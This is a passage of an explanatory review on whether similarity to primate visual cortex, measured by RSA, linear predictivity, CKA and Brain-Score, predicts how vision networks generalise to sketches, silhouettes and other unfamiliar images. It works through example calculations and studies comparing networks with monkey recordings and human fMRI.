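# Does Similarity to Primate Visual Cortex Predict How Vision Models Generalise to New Kinds of Images?

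## What is compared, and what counts as generalising

An artificial vision network takes in the pixels of an image, passes them through a series of layers and outputs a label such as "dog" or "chair". The visual cortex of monkeys and humans also works in stages, and for more than a decade researchers have measured how closely the responses inside a network match those they record in the brain. Cortical similarity is the general name for this match, whichever formula is used to measure it. It is less clear whether networks with high similarity scores are also good at recognising images unlike those they were trained on, such as sketches or silhouettes.

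### What the cortex and the network each supply

Vision models are compared with the primate ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. It starts in V1, the primary visual cortex, runs through V2 and V4, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. When a car comes closer or turns a corner, nearly every pixel of its image changes, but the responses in IT change much less. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, describe these responses as selective for the object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background. A linear readout, which classifies images using only a weighted sum of the responses, is therefore often enough to tell cars from faces.

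For their own recordings, the team rendered 49 objects, seven from each of seven categories, at random sizes, positions and angles against randomly chosen backgrounds to make 1,960 images. Two macaques viewed the images for 100 milliseconds at a time while electrode arrays recorded the firing of small groups of neurons at 168 sites in IT. Each image is represented by 168 numbers, one for each site's firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, averaged over 47 repetitions. The team isolated only 40 single neurons in IT.

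Researchers usually measure human brain responses with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen rather than neural firing. Each measuring point combines the activity of a very large number of neurons over seconds, but the scanner can cover the whole brain. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compares trained vision networks with human fMRI responses to the same natural images, and the best-matching regions are mostly in visual cortex.

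A network layer's response to an image is also a list of numbers, one for each unit. Cadieu and colleagues used the 4,096 units in the second-to-last layer of an influential 2012 network. No unit corresponds to a particular site in IT, so researchers can't compare the 4,096 numbers with the 168 one by one. Instead, they either fit weighted sums of the units to predict each site's responses to held-out images (linear predictivity), or compare which pairs of images produce similar responses in each system, the idea behind representational similarity analysis (RSA).

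### Which images count as unfamiliar

Researchers usually test a network on images held back at random from the collection that supplied its training images. These test images are in-distribution, meaning they are new to the network but of the same kind as its training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images differ from the training images in some systematic way, and OOD accuracy is the share of them that the network labels correctly. For a network trained on photographs, OOD images of a dog include a pencil sketch, a black silhouette, and a photograph with most of the contrast removed.

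Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues put together 17 sets of this sort for *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Five sets each change the images in a single way, giving sketches, silhouettes, edge-filtered images, images in the texture of a painting, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve degrade photographs, for example with increasing noise or blur. Ninety people sorted the images into 16 categories after seeing each for 200 milliseconds, and the team gave 52 networks the same task. Standard networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, were less accurate than people on average. The best networks exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, and the largest gains came from more training data.

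The extra images in a larger training set may include sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked this for CLIP, a network that learns from images and captions gathered on the web. Of the roughly 200 million web images they examined, at least 7.9% were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and the like. They trained one CLIP network on 57 million images that a classifier had marked as photographs, and another on 57 million images drawn at random. The two scored about equally well on photographs (39.7% and 37.0%), but on renditions the photograph-only network scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%. Whether a test image is OOD therefore depends on the training set, and anyone who compares networks with different training sets can easily mistake exposure to sketches for an ability to generalise to them.

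For people the definition breaks down. Nobody has a list of the images a person grew up with, and most adults have seen a great many drawings. For this reason Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, hold that OOD has no clear meaning for human observers, and they put a measure of difficulty in its place. They took the human data for 14 of the 17 manipulations and worked out how far each one, at each strength, moves human accuracy from its level on unaltered images:

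OOD score = (mean logit accuracy on altered images − mean logit accuracy on unaltered images) ÷ standard deviation of logit accuracy on unaltered images

The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches differences near 100%. On unaltered images, the mean logit was 2.14, an accuracy of just under 90%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A manipulation that lowered people's accuracy to 80% would score about −2.7, the number of standard deviations from that mean. The conditions fell into four groups, which the team calls reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People performed at chance in the extreme-OOD group.

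Sketches did not lower human accuracy significantly. The corrected p-value was about 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01, with only four observers per condition, so there may well be a small drop. Still, the result fits a remark in *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, that people identify line drawings easily, whereas networks need training on them to reach human levels. A sketch can be ordinary to a person even when it is far from everything in a network's training.

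### Shortcut features

A common explanation for why a network does well on new photographs but badly on sketches is that it relies on a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training images but fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to solve the task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label.

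Real data contain similar shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network that has learned to rely on the grass fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by using a metal token that identified the hospital, and it performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

In-distribution tests cannot distinguish a network that uses the intended rule from one that uses a shortcut, because both give the right answers. A cortical-similarity score would be valuable if it could distinguish them, by ranking the network that uses shape above the one that uses position. Its ability to do this depends partly on the images used to compute it. The macaque experiment used random backgrounds, which remove any link between an object and its usual surroundings. Natural photographs generally keep that link, so it is hard to tell a response to cows from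 a response to the grass around them.

### Effective robustness and adversarial robustness

A network that is better at everything will also tend to be better on OOD images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks and found how strong this tendency is. Among the 78 trained on ImageNet in the standard way, accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of that test set, almost perfectly. They therefore measure effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the trend among standard networks would lead one to expect:

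ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is the fitted trend. In the example below, the measured accuracies come from Taori and colleagues' explanation of the problem, and the expected values are invented for illustration.

| | Ordinary accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| Network B | 90% | 76% | 78% | −2 points |

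Network B labels more of the unfamiliar images correctly than network A does, but fewer than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, while A labels more than its own ordinary accuracy would suggest. Someone choosing a network to use would probably still take B. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) likewise notes that a network can have high effective robustness but low OOD accuracy, and that both should be high. Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as ordinary. This choice matters when networks were trained on different collections, so *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots OOD accuracy against two ordinary test sets, one from ImageNet and one from the YFCC collection.

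The distinction matters for cortical similarity because, if more accurate networks also match cortex better, similarity will correlate with OOD accuracy without improving on the prediction from the ordinary test score.

Adversarial robustness, a different property despite its similar name, is accuracy on images that somebody has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to make the network fail. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a widely used attack, projected gradient descent, in which the attacker repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. In their work on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues count such images as a kind of OOD data, the worst case for one particular model. A sketch, however, is a large and visible change that nobody designed to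 make a network fail.

Training against adversarial attacks does not reliably help with other unfamiliar images. In their 2021 comparison across 17 datasets, Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly a network was adversarially trained, the more it suffered from random degradations. Rotating images by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%, although the same rotation had no significant effect on people in the analysis by Xu and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also reports that adversarial training typically harms robustness on most out-of-distribution datasets. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = −0.05) between effective robustness under attack and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

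One adversarially trained network in the same study was an exception on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, and its plain accuracy was 5.7 points higher than that of its counterpart without adversarial training. The effect can be positive or negative depending on the images, so measuring a gain in adversarial robustness can't replace testing on sketches.

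### The hope, and three meanings of "predicts"

Primates recognise objects in photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches. *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better* (I Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues, 2024) argues that responses in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, with a fixed linear readout, are enough for this. If so, IT carries features that survive changes of style, and a network with similar responses might carry them too. Networks seem to have room to improve, since *SEVA* (2023), a sketch benchmark, cites earlier work in which networks trained on natural images fell short of IT on new kinds of images.

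In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), a network with a front end modelled on the early visual area V2 substantially outperforms all baselines of the same architecture on the out-of-distribution images from the 2021 comparison.

"Predicts" can mean several things here, and they need different evidence. One meaning is that, across many networks, those more similar to cortex tend to generalise better. I Gusti Bagus and colleagues report such a trend across 155 networks. A trend like this can arise even if neither property affects the other, for example if larger training sets improve both the match to cortex and the accuracy on sketches.

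The claim can also be about an intervention, that making a network more similar to cortex will make it generalise better. Testing this means adding the match to cortical recordings to a network's training objective and comparing the result with a network whose training was otherwise the same. I Gusti Bagus and colleagues also did this, with a single network design, and reported a gain. A positive result would make cortical recordings useful for training even if the scores of existing networks predicted their OOD accuracy poorly.

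Someone with a single network wants to predict from its similarity score how it will behave on images nobody has tried yet. A trend across networks is a weak basis for that prediction. If the correlation is 0.5, for example, similarity accounts for a quarter of the variance in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and a given network's accuracy can be far from what the trend predicts.

Even an exact prediction of a network's accuracy would not show which images it gets wrong. Two observers who are each right on 95% of images agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never get the same image wrong. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also measured error consistency, which discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that networks and people made substantially different errors even as the gap in accuracy closed. In 2026, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 31 networks,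 and none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

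## How representational similarity analysis produces a score

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with visual cortex. Researchers first measure how much each system's responses differ between every pair of images. They then correlate the two sets of differences to get a single score.

The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* traces the idea behind the method to a dispute among philosophers in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed treating a brain's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and comparing two people by where the same object falls in each person's space. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same number of neurons or the same connections, so the two spaces have no common coordinates. In 2000, Laakso and Cottrell got around this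 problem in artificial networks of different sizes by comparing where each pattern lies relative to the other patterns in its own network.

### From responses to a table of distances

Both systems receive the same images. The responses of all the sites or units to one image form its response pattern, and researchers compute a distance between the patterns for every two images. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list the popular choices, which include these two:

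Correlation distance: d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Euclidean distance: d(i, j) = √( Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² )

Here xᵢ is the response pattern to image i, xᵢₖ is the response of unit k to that image, and r is the Pearson correlation across units. Suppose three sites respond to one image with 2, 4 and 6 spikes and to another with 4, 8 and 12. The two patterns are perfectly correlated, so their correlation distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is √56, or about 7.5. The choice between the two distances therefore depends on whether a stronger response with the same shape should count as different.

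Noise in the recordings makes distances too large. Even if a monkey sees the same image twice, the two recorded patterns differ a little, so the Euclidean distance between them is above zero. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, avoid this by using cross-validated distances. They calculate the difference between two images' patterns separately in two independent parts of the data, multiply the two differences site by site, and add up the products. A real difference appears in both parts, so it contributes to the sum. Noise is unrelated between the parts, so its contribution averages out to zero, though it can make an individual estimate negative.

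The distances go into a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with one row and one column for each image. The diagonal holds zeros, because an image does not differ from itself, and the triangles above and below it hold the same distances. A set of N images therefore gives N(N − 1)/2 separate distances, or 4,186 for 92 images.

### Correlating the two tables

The score is the correlation between the upper triangles of the two RDMs:

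RSA score = ρ( d_cortex(i, j), d_network(i, j) ), over all pairs with i < j

The symbol ρ usually stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank before correlating. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because fMRI may stretch or compress the underlying neural distances. If it does, we can expect a network to predict which pairs of images are further apart, but not by how much.

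Four images, of a dog, a cat, a car and a boat, are enough to show the calculation. The distances below are invented, with their ranks in brackets. The last column is for a system that detects only whether an image shows something animate.

| Pair | Cortex | Network | Animate or inanimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 0.20 (1) | 0.10 (1) | 0 (1.5) |
| Car–boat | 0.30 (2) | 0.40 (2) | 0 (1.5) |
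| Cat–boat | 0.70 (3) | 0.60 (4) | 1 (4.5) |
| Dog–boat | 0.80 (4) | 0.50 (3) | 1 (4.5) |
| Cat–car | 0.85 (5) | 0.70 (5) | 1 (4.5) |
| Dog–car | 0.90 (6) | 0.80 (6) | 1 (4.5) |

The network ranks the pairs as cortex does, except that it swaps cat–boat and dog–boat. When no ranks are tied, Spearman's correlation for m pairs is 1 − 6Σδ² / (m(m² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here m is 6, and the two swapped pairs each differ by one rank, so Σδ² is 2 and the network scores 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94.

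A system can score highly by capturing only coarse category structure. The animate-or-inanimate system cannot tell a dog from a cat or a car from a boat, yet it scores 0.83, because most of the variation in the cortical distances is the difference between the two within-group pairs and the four between-group pairs, which this system reproduces. A Pearson correlation on the raw distances would even rank this system above the network, at 0.97 against 0.91.

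Part of the problem is how Spearman's correlation treats ties. Kendall's tau-a is stricter because a tie adds nothing to the score. It compares every pair of the six distances, 15 pairs in all, and counts how often both systems put the two distances in the same order. It then subtracts the number of times they disagree and divides by 15. The network agrees with cortex on 14 pairs and disagrees on one, so it scores 0.87. The animate-or-inanimate system agrees on 8 pairs and has ties on the other 7, so its score falls to 0.53.

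Nili and colleagues showed that the choice of correlation can change which model scores highest. They simulated 12 participants by adding noise to one known set of 92 response patterns, then tested several candidate RDMs, including the true one. The true RDM came first with tau-a, but two simple category models scored significantly higher than it with Spearman's correlation. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* uses tau-a for this reason when comparing models with human and monkey IT. A high RSA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which correlation produced it and how a simple category model scores on the same images.

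### What the score leaves out

An RDM does not record which unit produced which response, so shuffling a network's units leaves every distance the same. Doubling every response doesn't change the order of the distances either, because correlation distances stay the same and Euclidean distances all double.

A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units but preserves the lengths of the patterns and the angles between them. It therefore leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. It generally changes correlation distances, because the Pearson correlation first subtracts each pattern's average across units, and a rotation changes that average. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies RSA in its original form as sensitive to rotation. Two studies that both report "an RSA score" may therefore disagree about whether two systems are the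 same if they use different distance measures.

The RDM doesn't record which units produced the responses, so the systems being compared don't need to share any units. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses RSA to compare fMRI patterns, scalp electrical signals at particular moments, and the layers of a network, using the 276 pairwise distances among 24 object conditions.

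Fodor and Lepore thought this left out too much. One person might place a dog by its size (small) and speed (medium), and another by its usefulness (small) and furriness (medium). The dog would have the same position in both spaces, although they represent it differently. The objection also applies to networks and cortex whenever different visual features produce similar distances.

### The comparison of human and monkey IT

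RSA became prominent in vision research through a comparison of humans and monkeys. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed both species the same 92 images of real-world objects and measured the response pattern in IT to each one. They used fMRI in the humans and recordings from single neurons in the monkeys, as the review *Representational maps in the brain* describes. Measuring points in one species could not be matched with neurons in the other, but RSA could still compare the two data sets because each yields a 92 by 92 table of distances.

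Responses clustered by category in both species, and the clusters matched. The main division in human IT was between animate and inanimate objects, and human and animal faces formed their own cluster within the animate group. MRC CBU's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, a page from a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a measure of mismatch for single images. For each image i, it correlates the 91 distances to the other images between the two species and computes (1 − rᵢ)², where rᵢ is that correlation.

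According to MRC CBU, neither early visual cortex nor simple computational models of image features showed these clusters. The categories therefore do not simply reflect similarity in low-level features, at least as far as those models capture them. This is good evidence, from two very different recording methods, that human and monkey IT share a coarse organisation, but it is weaker evidence about finer detail. When Nili and colleagues tested models on the human data, which came from four people, Spearman's correlation again favoured the category models.

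### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of human IT would not score 1, because the recordings are noisy and people differ. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score it would reach. Nili and colleagues give a lower and an upper bound for it.

For the upper value, researchers convert each participant's distances to ranks, average these across participants, and correlate the average with each participant's own RDM. The average includes every participant's noise, so it fits their data slightly too well, and no single RDM can have a higher average correlation with the participants' RDMs. For the lower value, they correlate each participant's RDM with the average of the other participants' RDMs. That average comes from limited data, so the resulting correlation underestimates what the true RDM would achieve.

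A score of 0.40 is excellent if the ceiling is 0.45 and poor if it is 0.90. Researchers need a better model if none reaches the ceiling, and better recordings if one reaches a ceiling far below 1, since the present ones can't be used to find what the model still gets wrong.

Comparing a score with zero is much less informative. Schütt and colleagues point out that RDM correlations tend to be positive even for very different systems, because physically similar images produce similar responses in almost any system. A significant result mainly shows that the two systems share some information about the images. It does not show that the brain uses this information. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) treat use as a separate question in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, and answering it requires evidence about what happens downstream of the response.

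### Single images or whole categories

Researchers can fill the RDM with distances between single images or between categories. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* reports both for macaques shown 3,200 images in eight categories. The image-level RDM is 3,200 by 3,200 and holds about 5.1 million separate distances. The category-level RDM uses the median distance between all images of one category and all images of another, so it is eight by eight and holds only 28 distances between different categories.

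Taking medians removes much of the noise, but also the differences between one car and another. A network could match IT's distances between cars, boats and faces but arrange the individual cars quite differently, so a high category-level score does not imply a high image-level one. In the four-image example, merging the dog with the cat and the car with the boat would leave only one distance, so no correlation could be computed.

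### From the sample to new subjects and new images

A score comes from the subjects and images in one experiment, and researchers usually want to know whether it would hold for others. With enough human participants, they can check fairly easily whether it would hold for new people by computing the score for each participant and seeing how much it varies. Nili and colleagues require at least 12 participants for their standard test. Studies of monkeys often have only two animals, which Schütt and colleagues warn may be too few to draw conclusions about other monkeys.

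Estimating how much a score would vary with new images is harder, because the distances in an RDM are not independent. In a set of N images, one unusual image affects all N − 1 distances that involve it. Schütt and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of images from the original set, with some images appearing more than once, and recomputes the score each time. They leave out the distance between an image and its own copy, because it is zero in every system and would raise every score.

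To allow for new subjects and new images at once, an obvious method is to redraw both. Schütt and colleagues found that this counts the measurement noise three times. Their correction combines three bootstrap variances, V:

V_corrected = 2(V_subjects + V_images) − V_both

V_subjects comes from redrawing only the subjects, V_images from redrawing only the images, and V_both from redrawing both. Each of the first two contains the noise once and V_both contains it three times, so the combination contains it once (2 × 2 − 3 = 1), as it should.

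The correction makes the margin of error accurate, but only for images of the same kind as the experiment's, because the bootstrap treats those images as a random sample from a population. If they are all rendered objects on photographic backgrounds, the margin of error covers new images made the same way but not sketches or silhouettes, however many images the experiment used.

### Linear predictivity, the HvM images and Brain-Score

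Many published comparisons with cortex use linear predictivity, the weighted-sum method, and not RSA. For a recording site s, the formula is:

predicted response of s to image i = b_s + Σₖ w_sk xᵢₖ

Researchers fit the weights w_sk and the constant b_s on some of the images, correlate the predictions for the remaining images with the recordings, and usually take the median correlation across sites.

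The weighted sum has to be tested on images that were not used to fit it. When a network layer has more units than there are images, a weighted sum can generally reproduce any set of responses to the images used for fitting, including pure noise. The layer that Cadieu and colleagues used had about twice as many units as they had images, and predicting all of their IT sites takes 688,128 weights. Schütt and colleagues note that such a fit needs a lot of data and strong assumptions about the weights, for example that they should be small. The score therefore depends on those assumptions as well as on the network.

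Majaj and colleagues published recordings from V4 and IT in macaques in 2015, and these are often used for this purpose. Their 5,760 images, known as HvM, show 64 rendered objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The images were built in the same way as those of Cadieu and colleagues, with position, size and viewing angle varying little in some and a great deal in others.

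Brain-Score, a public benchmark that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks networks using these recordings among others. Its original version measured linear predictivity for V4 and IT, corrected each value for noise in the recordings, and averaged the results with a measure of how closely the network's errors resemble people's. Later versions added further data, including V1 and V2. A network's overall Brain-Score therefore combines a behavioural score with a neural score based mostly on regression, and neither part is an RSA score.

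### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks with each other, and researchers can apply it to cortical recordings as well. Like RSA, it needs no fitting. Researchers subtract each unit's average response across images and then, for every two images, multiply the responses unit by unit and add up the products. The result is a table S of inner products, which are large and positive for similar patterns. The standard linear version compares two such tables, S and S′, as follows:

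CKA = Σ Sᵢⱼ S′ᵢⱼ / √( Σ Sᵢⱼ² × Σ S′ᵢⱼ² )

The sums run over all entries, including the diagonal. For centred responses, the table contains the same information as a table of squared Euclidean distances. Unlike RSA with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the entries, CKA uses their sizes, so a few images with very strong responses can dominate the score. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if one system's responses are rotated or all scaled by the same factor. Klabunde and colleagues mention recent work that recommends a corrected version of CKA, especially when there are fewer images than units, as is usual with large networks.

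### Why the measures can disagree

RSA, linear predictivity and CKA can give very different scores for the same data. In the invented example below, cortex has two sites and the network has two units. The numbers are responses relative to each site's or unit's average.

| Image | Cortex, site A | Cortex, site B | Network, unit 1 | Network, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
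| Dog on road | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Car on grass | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Car on road | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Site A and unit 1 respond to the object, and site B and unit 2 respond to the background. The object has three times as much effect as the background in cortex, but only a third as much in the network.

Linear predictivity is perfect because site A's response is always three times unit 1's and site B's is always a third of unit 2's. If those relations hold on other images, the weighted sums will predict the responses to those images exactly too. RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation gives only 0.5. In cortex, the two dogs are 2 apart and a dog and a car on the same background are 6 apart, but in the network those distances are swapped. CKA gives 0.22 because it also takes account of how large the differences are.

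Linear predictivity is high if the network has the information that cortex has, even if that information accounts for little of the variation in the network's responses. RSA and CKA are high only if it also accounts for a similar share of the variation in both, unless researchers fit weights to the network's features before computing the distances. The regression also runs in only one direction, from the network to IT, so a network may have thousands of features that IT lacks and still predict IT well. The fit can set the weights of those features close to zero, whereas in an ordinary RDM they contribute to every distance.

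A network that relies on grass to recognise cows could score highly on linear predictivity as long as some of its units respond to the animal's shape, even if the background largely determines its answers. If a study finds that Brain-Score correlates with accuracy on sketches, RSA and CKA scores still may not, so each measure needs to be tested separately.

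## How well the scores tell networks apart

A cortical-similarity score can help predict which networks will generalise to sketches or silhouettes only if the networks get different scores. In 2014 the scores clearly differed, because researchers were comparing the first successful deep networks with much weaker models of vision. Most comparisons now are between networks that all recognise objects well, and their scores often differ only slightly.

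### The first comparisons, in 2014

In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) used RSA to compare 37 models with human and monkey IT on the same object images. The models ranged from hand-designed image features to a deep network trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Many correlated significantly with IT, but those trained without labels largely missed IT's grouping of images by category. The deep network matched IT best, but it explained the IT data fully only after the researchers reweighted its features and added combinations of them that separate animate from inanimate objects, and faces from everything else.

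In the same year, Cadieu and colleagues applied three kinds of measure to three deep networks, simple models of V1 and V2, and HMAX, an older model of the ventral stream. To allow for the small number of recording sites and the noise in the recordings, they took 80 units from each model, added matching noise, and compared them with 80 sites in IT. The first measure was how well a classifier could read the object's category from the responses. The older models stayed near chance, all three deep networks did better than recordings from V4, and only the one by Zeiler and Fergus matched IT. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest gave similar results.

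The second measure was linear predictivity. The deep networks predicted IT responses about as well as the V4 recordings did. The third measure was RSA on the average responses to each of the 49 objects. All three deep networks agreed with IT less closely than one half of the IT sites agreed with the other. Two of them reached that level when the team fitted weighted sums of their units to the IT responses and computed the distances from the fitted responses.

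Another result suggested that good networks would be hard to tell apart. Cadieu and colleagues measured how well each model predicted each IT site, then correlated these scores across sites for pairs of models. The correlation was 0.96 for the two networks that matched IT best, so they did well and badly on almost the same sites. It was only 0.48 for the Zeiler and Fergus network and the V4 recordings, although their overall scores were similar. The team left open whether the networks and IT rely on similar mechanisms. They also noted that object-recognition performance separates models only when the objects vary a lot in position, size and angle, so the choice of images affects how much a comparison can reveal.

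### Training and fitting

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured separately how much of the match comes from a network's design, its training, and the fitting of its features to cortex. They used fMRI recordings of 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, objects and places on a grey background. The nine networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.2 million and 138 million parameters, and all had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The team also made an untrained version of each network with random weights.

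For the fitting, the team first reduced each layer to the 100 directions along which its responses to 3,020 other photographs varied most, and computed an RDM for each direction. They then looked for the weighted sum of these RDMs that best matched the human one, and combined the layers in the same way. They chose the weights using some of the people and images, and computed the score, a Spearman correlation, on others.

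The table gives the average share of explainable variance that the networks accounted for, where 100% is roughly the noise ceiling. "Unfitted" means the team weighted whole layers but left the features within each layer unchanged.

| | Unfitted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% | 48% |

Training raised the unfitted share from 12% to 19%, a gain of seven percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a 57% relative improvement. The abstract also reports a 124% improvement from fitting the trained networks. That calculation starts from 21%, but the paper elsewhere gives the trained, unfitted share as 19%, which would make the improvement about 150%. With either starting figure, fitting added much more than training did.

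Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned many of the right features but in the wrong proportions, like the network in the earlier example that gave the background too much weight. Fitting can scale down the overrepresented features and bring the network's RDM closer to the human one.

Fitting therefore also removes differences between networks. The team counted a difference as large enough to matter if it exceeded the variation in how well people's data predict each other's. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than this, and after fitting none did. Mobilenet had the lowest score of the nine networks when untrained and unfitted, and the highest when trained and fitted.

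This makes fitted scores useful for testing whether a network contains the features cortex uses, but poor for ranking networks that all contain them.

### Different designs with nearly the same score

The nine networks were a small sample, and all had learned the same task from nearly the same photographs. In *A Large-Scale Examination of Inductive Biases*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks with fMRI recordings of people viewing photographs, taken from the large Natural Scenes Dataset. They varied the architecture, training task and training images one at a time. Networks with very different architectures or tasks matched cortex almost equally well, and the training images made the most consistent difference.

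Fitting may again be part of the reason. In *One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos*, Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues (2025) report that Conwell and colleagues also compared the measures, and that RSA on fitted features often failed to show differences between networks. Sartzetaki and colleagues therefore used RSA without fitting to compare 99 networks with fMRI responses from ten people to 102 three-second videos. They found that networks that process motion across frames matched early visual regions better, while the task a network had learned mattered more in later regions. Unfitted scores can therefore separate groups of networks, even if they cannot separate every pair.

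In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used the same video recordings to find how many networks are tied with the best one. They tested 47 networks in 19 visual regions, using both RSA and linear predictivity. For each region, they took the top network and repeatedly resampled the ten people at random to calculate a 95% confidence interval for its average score. They counted any other network whose average fell inside that interval as effectively equivalent.

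Most regions had several such networks. V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video, had the highest overall scores, but two versions of CLIP and a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes were also among the best. These networks differ in architecture, training data and task. On linear predictivity, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's responses did in almost every region, which leaves little room for a better network to stand out. RSA showed no similar sign of saturation.

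The word "equivalent" is somewhat too strong. The interval is wide because people differ, but both networks are scored against the same people, so a network inside the interval could still be reliably worse than the top one. Comparing the two scores person by person would remove much of that variation and would probably separate some of the tied networks. The scores also clearly separated weak networks from strong ones. The 26 networks from a collection called Taskonomy, trained on indoor scenes, consistently scored below all the others.

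### Equal predictions that recover different responses

Linear predictivity is averaged over a region's measuring points, so two networks can have the same score for different reasons. The region's responses vary along several dimensions, each a pattern across those points. One network might predict the main dimension very well and miss the rest, while another predicts several moderately well.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to see this difference. They used fMRI responses from eight people to 515 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, covering areas V1 to V4 but not IT. Each person had seen each photograph several times. The team split the repetitions into two halves, predicted one half from the other, and kept the response dimensions that appeared reliably in the predictions. Three dimensions carried 88.6% of the total weight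 on average. For a network, they then measured how much of each dimension its predictions recover:

coverage of dimension u = ‖Qᵀu‖²

Here u is a pattern of length 1 across measuring points, and the columns of Q are perpendicular patterns of length 1 from which all the network's predictions can be built. Coverage is 1 if the predictions can reproduce the dimension completely and 0 if they can't reproduce any of it. When the team predicted one person's responses from another's, coverage was 0.96 for the most reliable dimension and averaged 0.87 over the first ten.

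The comparison covered four architectures, each with ImageNet training and with random weights. In 29 pairs, the trained and random versions of one architecture had linear predictivity within 0.01 of each other, with an average difference of 0.0024. Average coverage in these pairs was 0.149 higher for the trained version. Pairs of human brains with similarly close linear predictivity rarely differed in coverage by more than 0.035, but 23 of the 29 network pairs did, and the trained network had higher coverage in 21 of them.

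A network trained on a million photographs thus scored about the same on linear predictivity as an untrained one. The team chose the 29 pairs because their scores were so close, so the pairs do not show how common such ties are. Such ties may also be rarer in IT, where training usually matters more than in early visual areas.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

A more direct test of what RSA can distinguish is to change what networks have to learn and see whether the score changes. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on ImageNet photographs using 2 to 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000.

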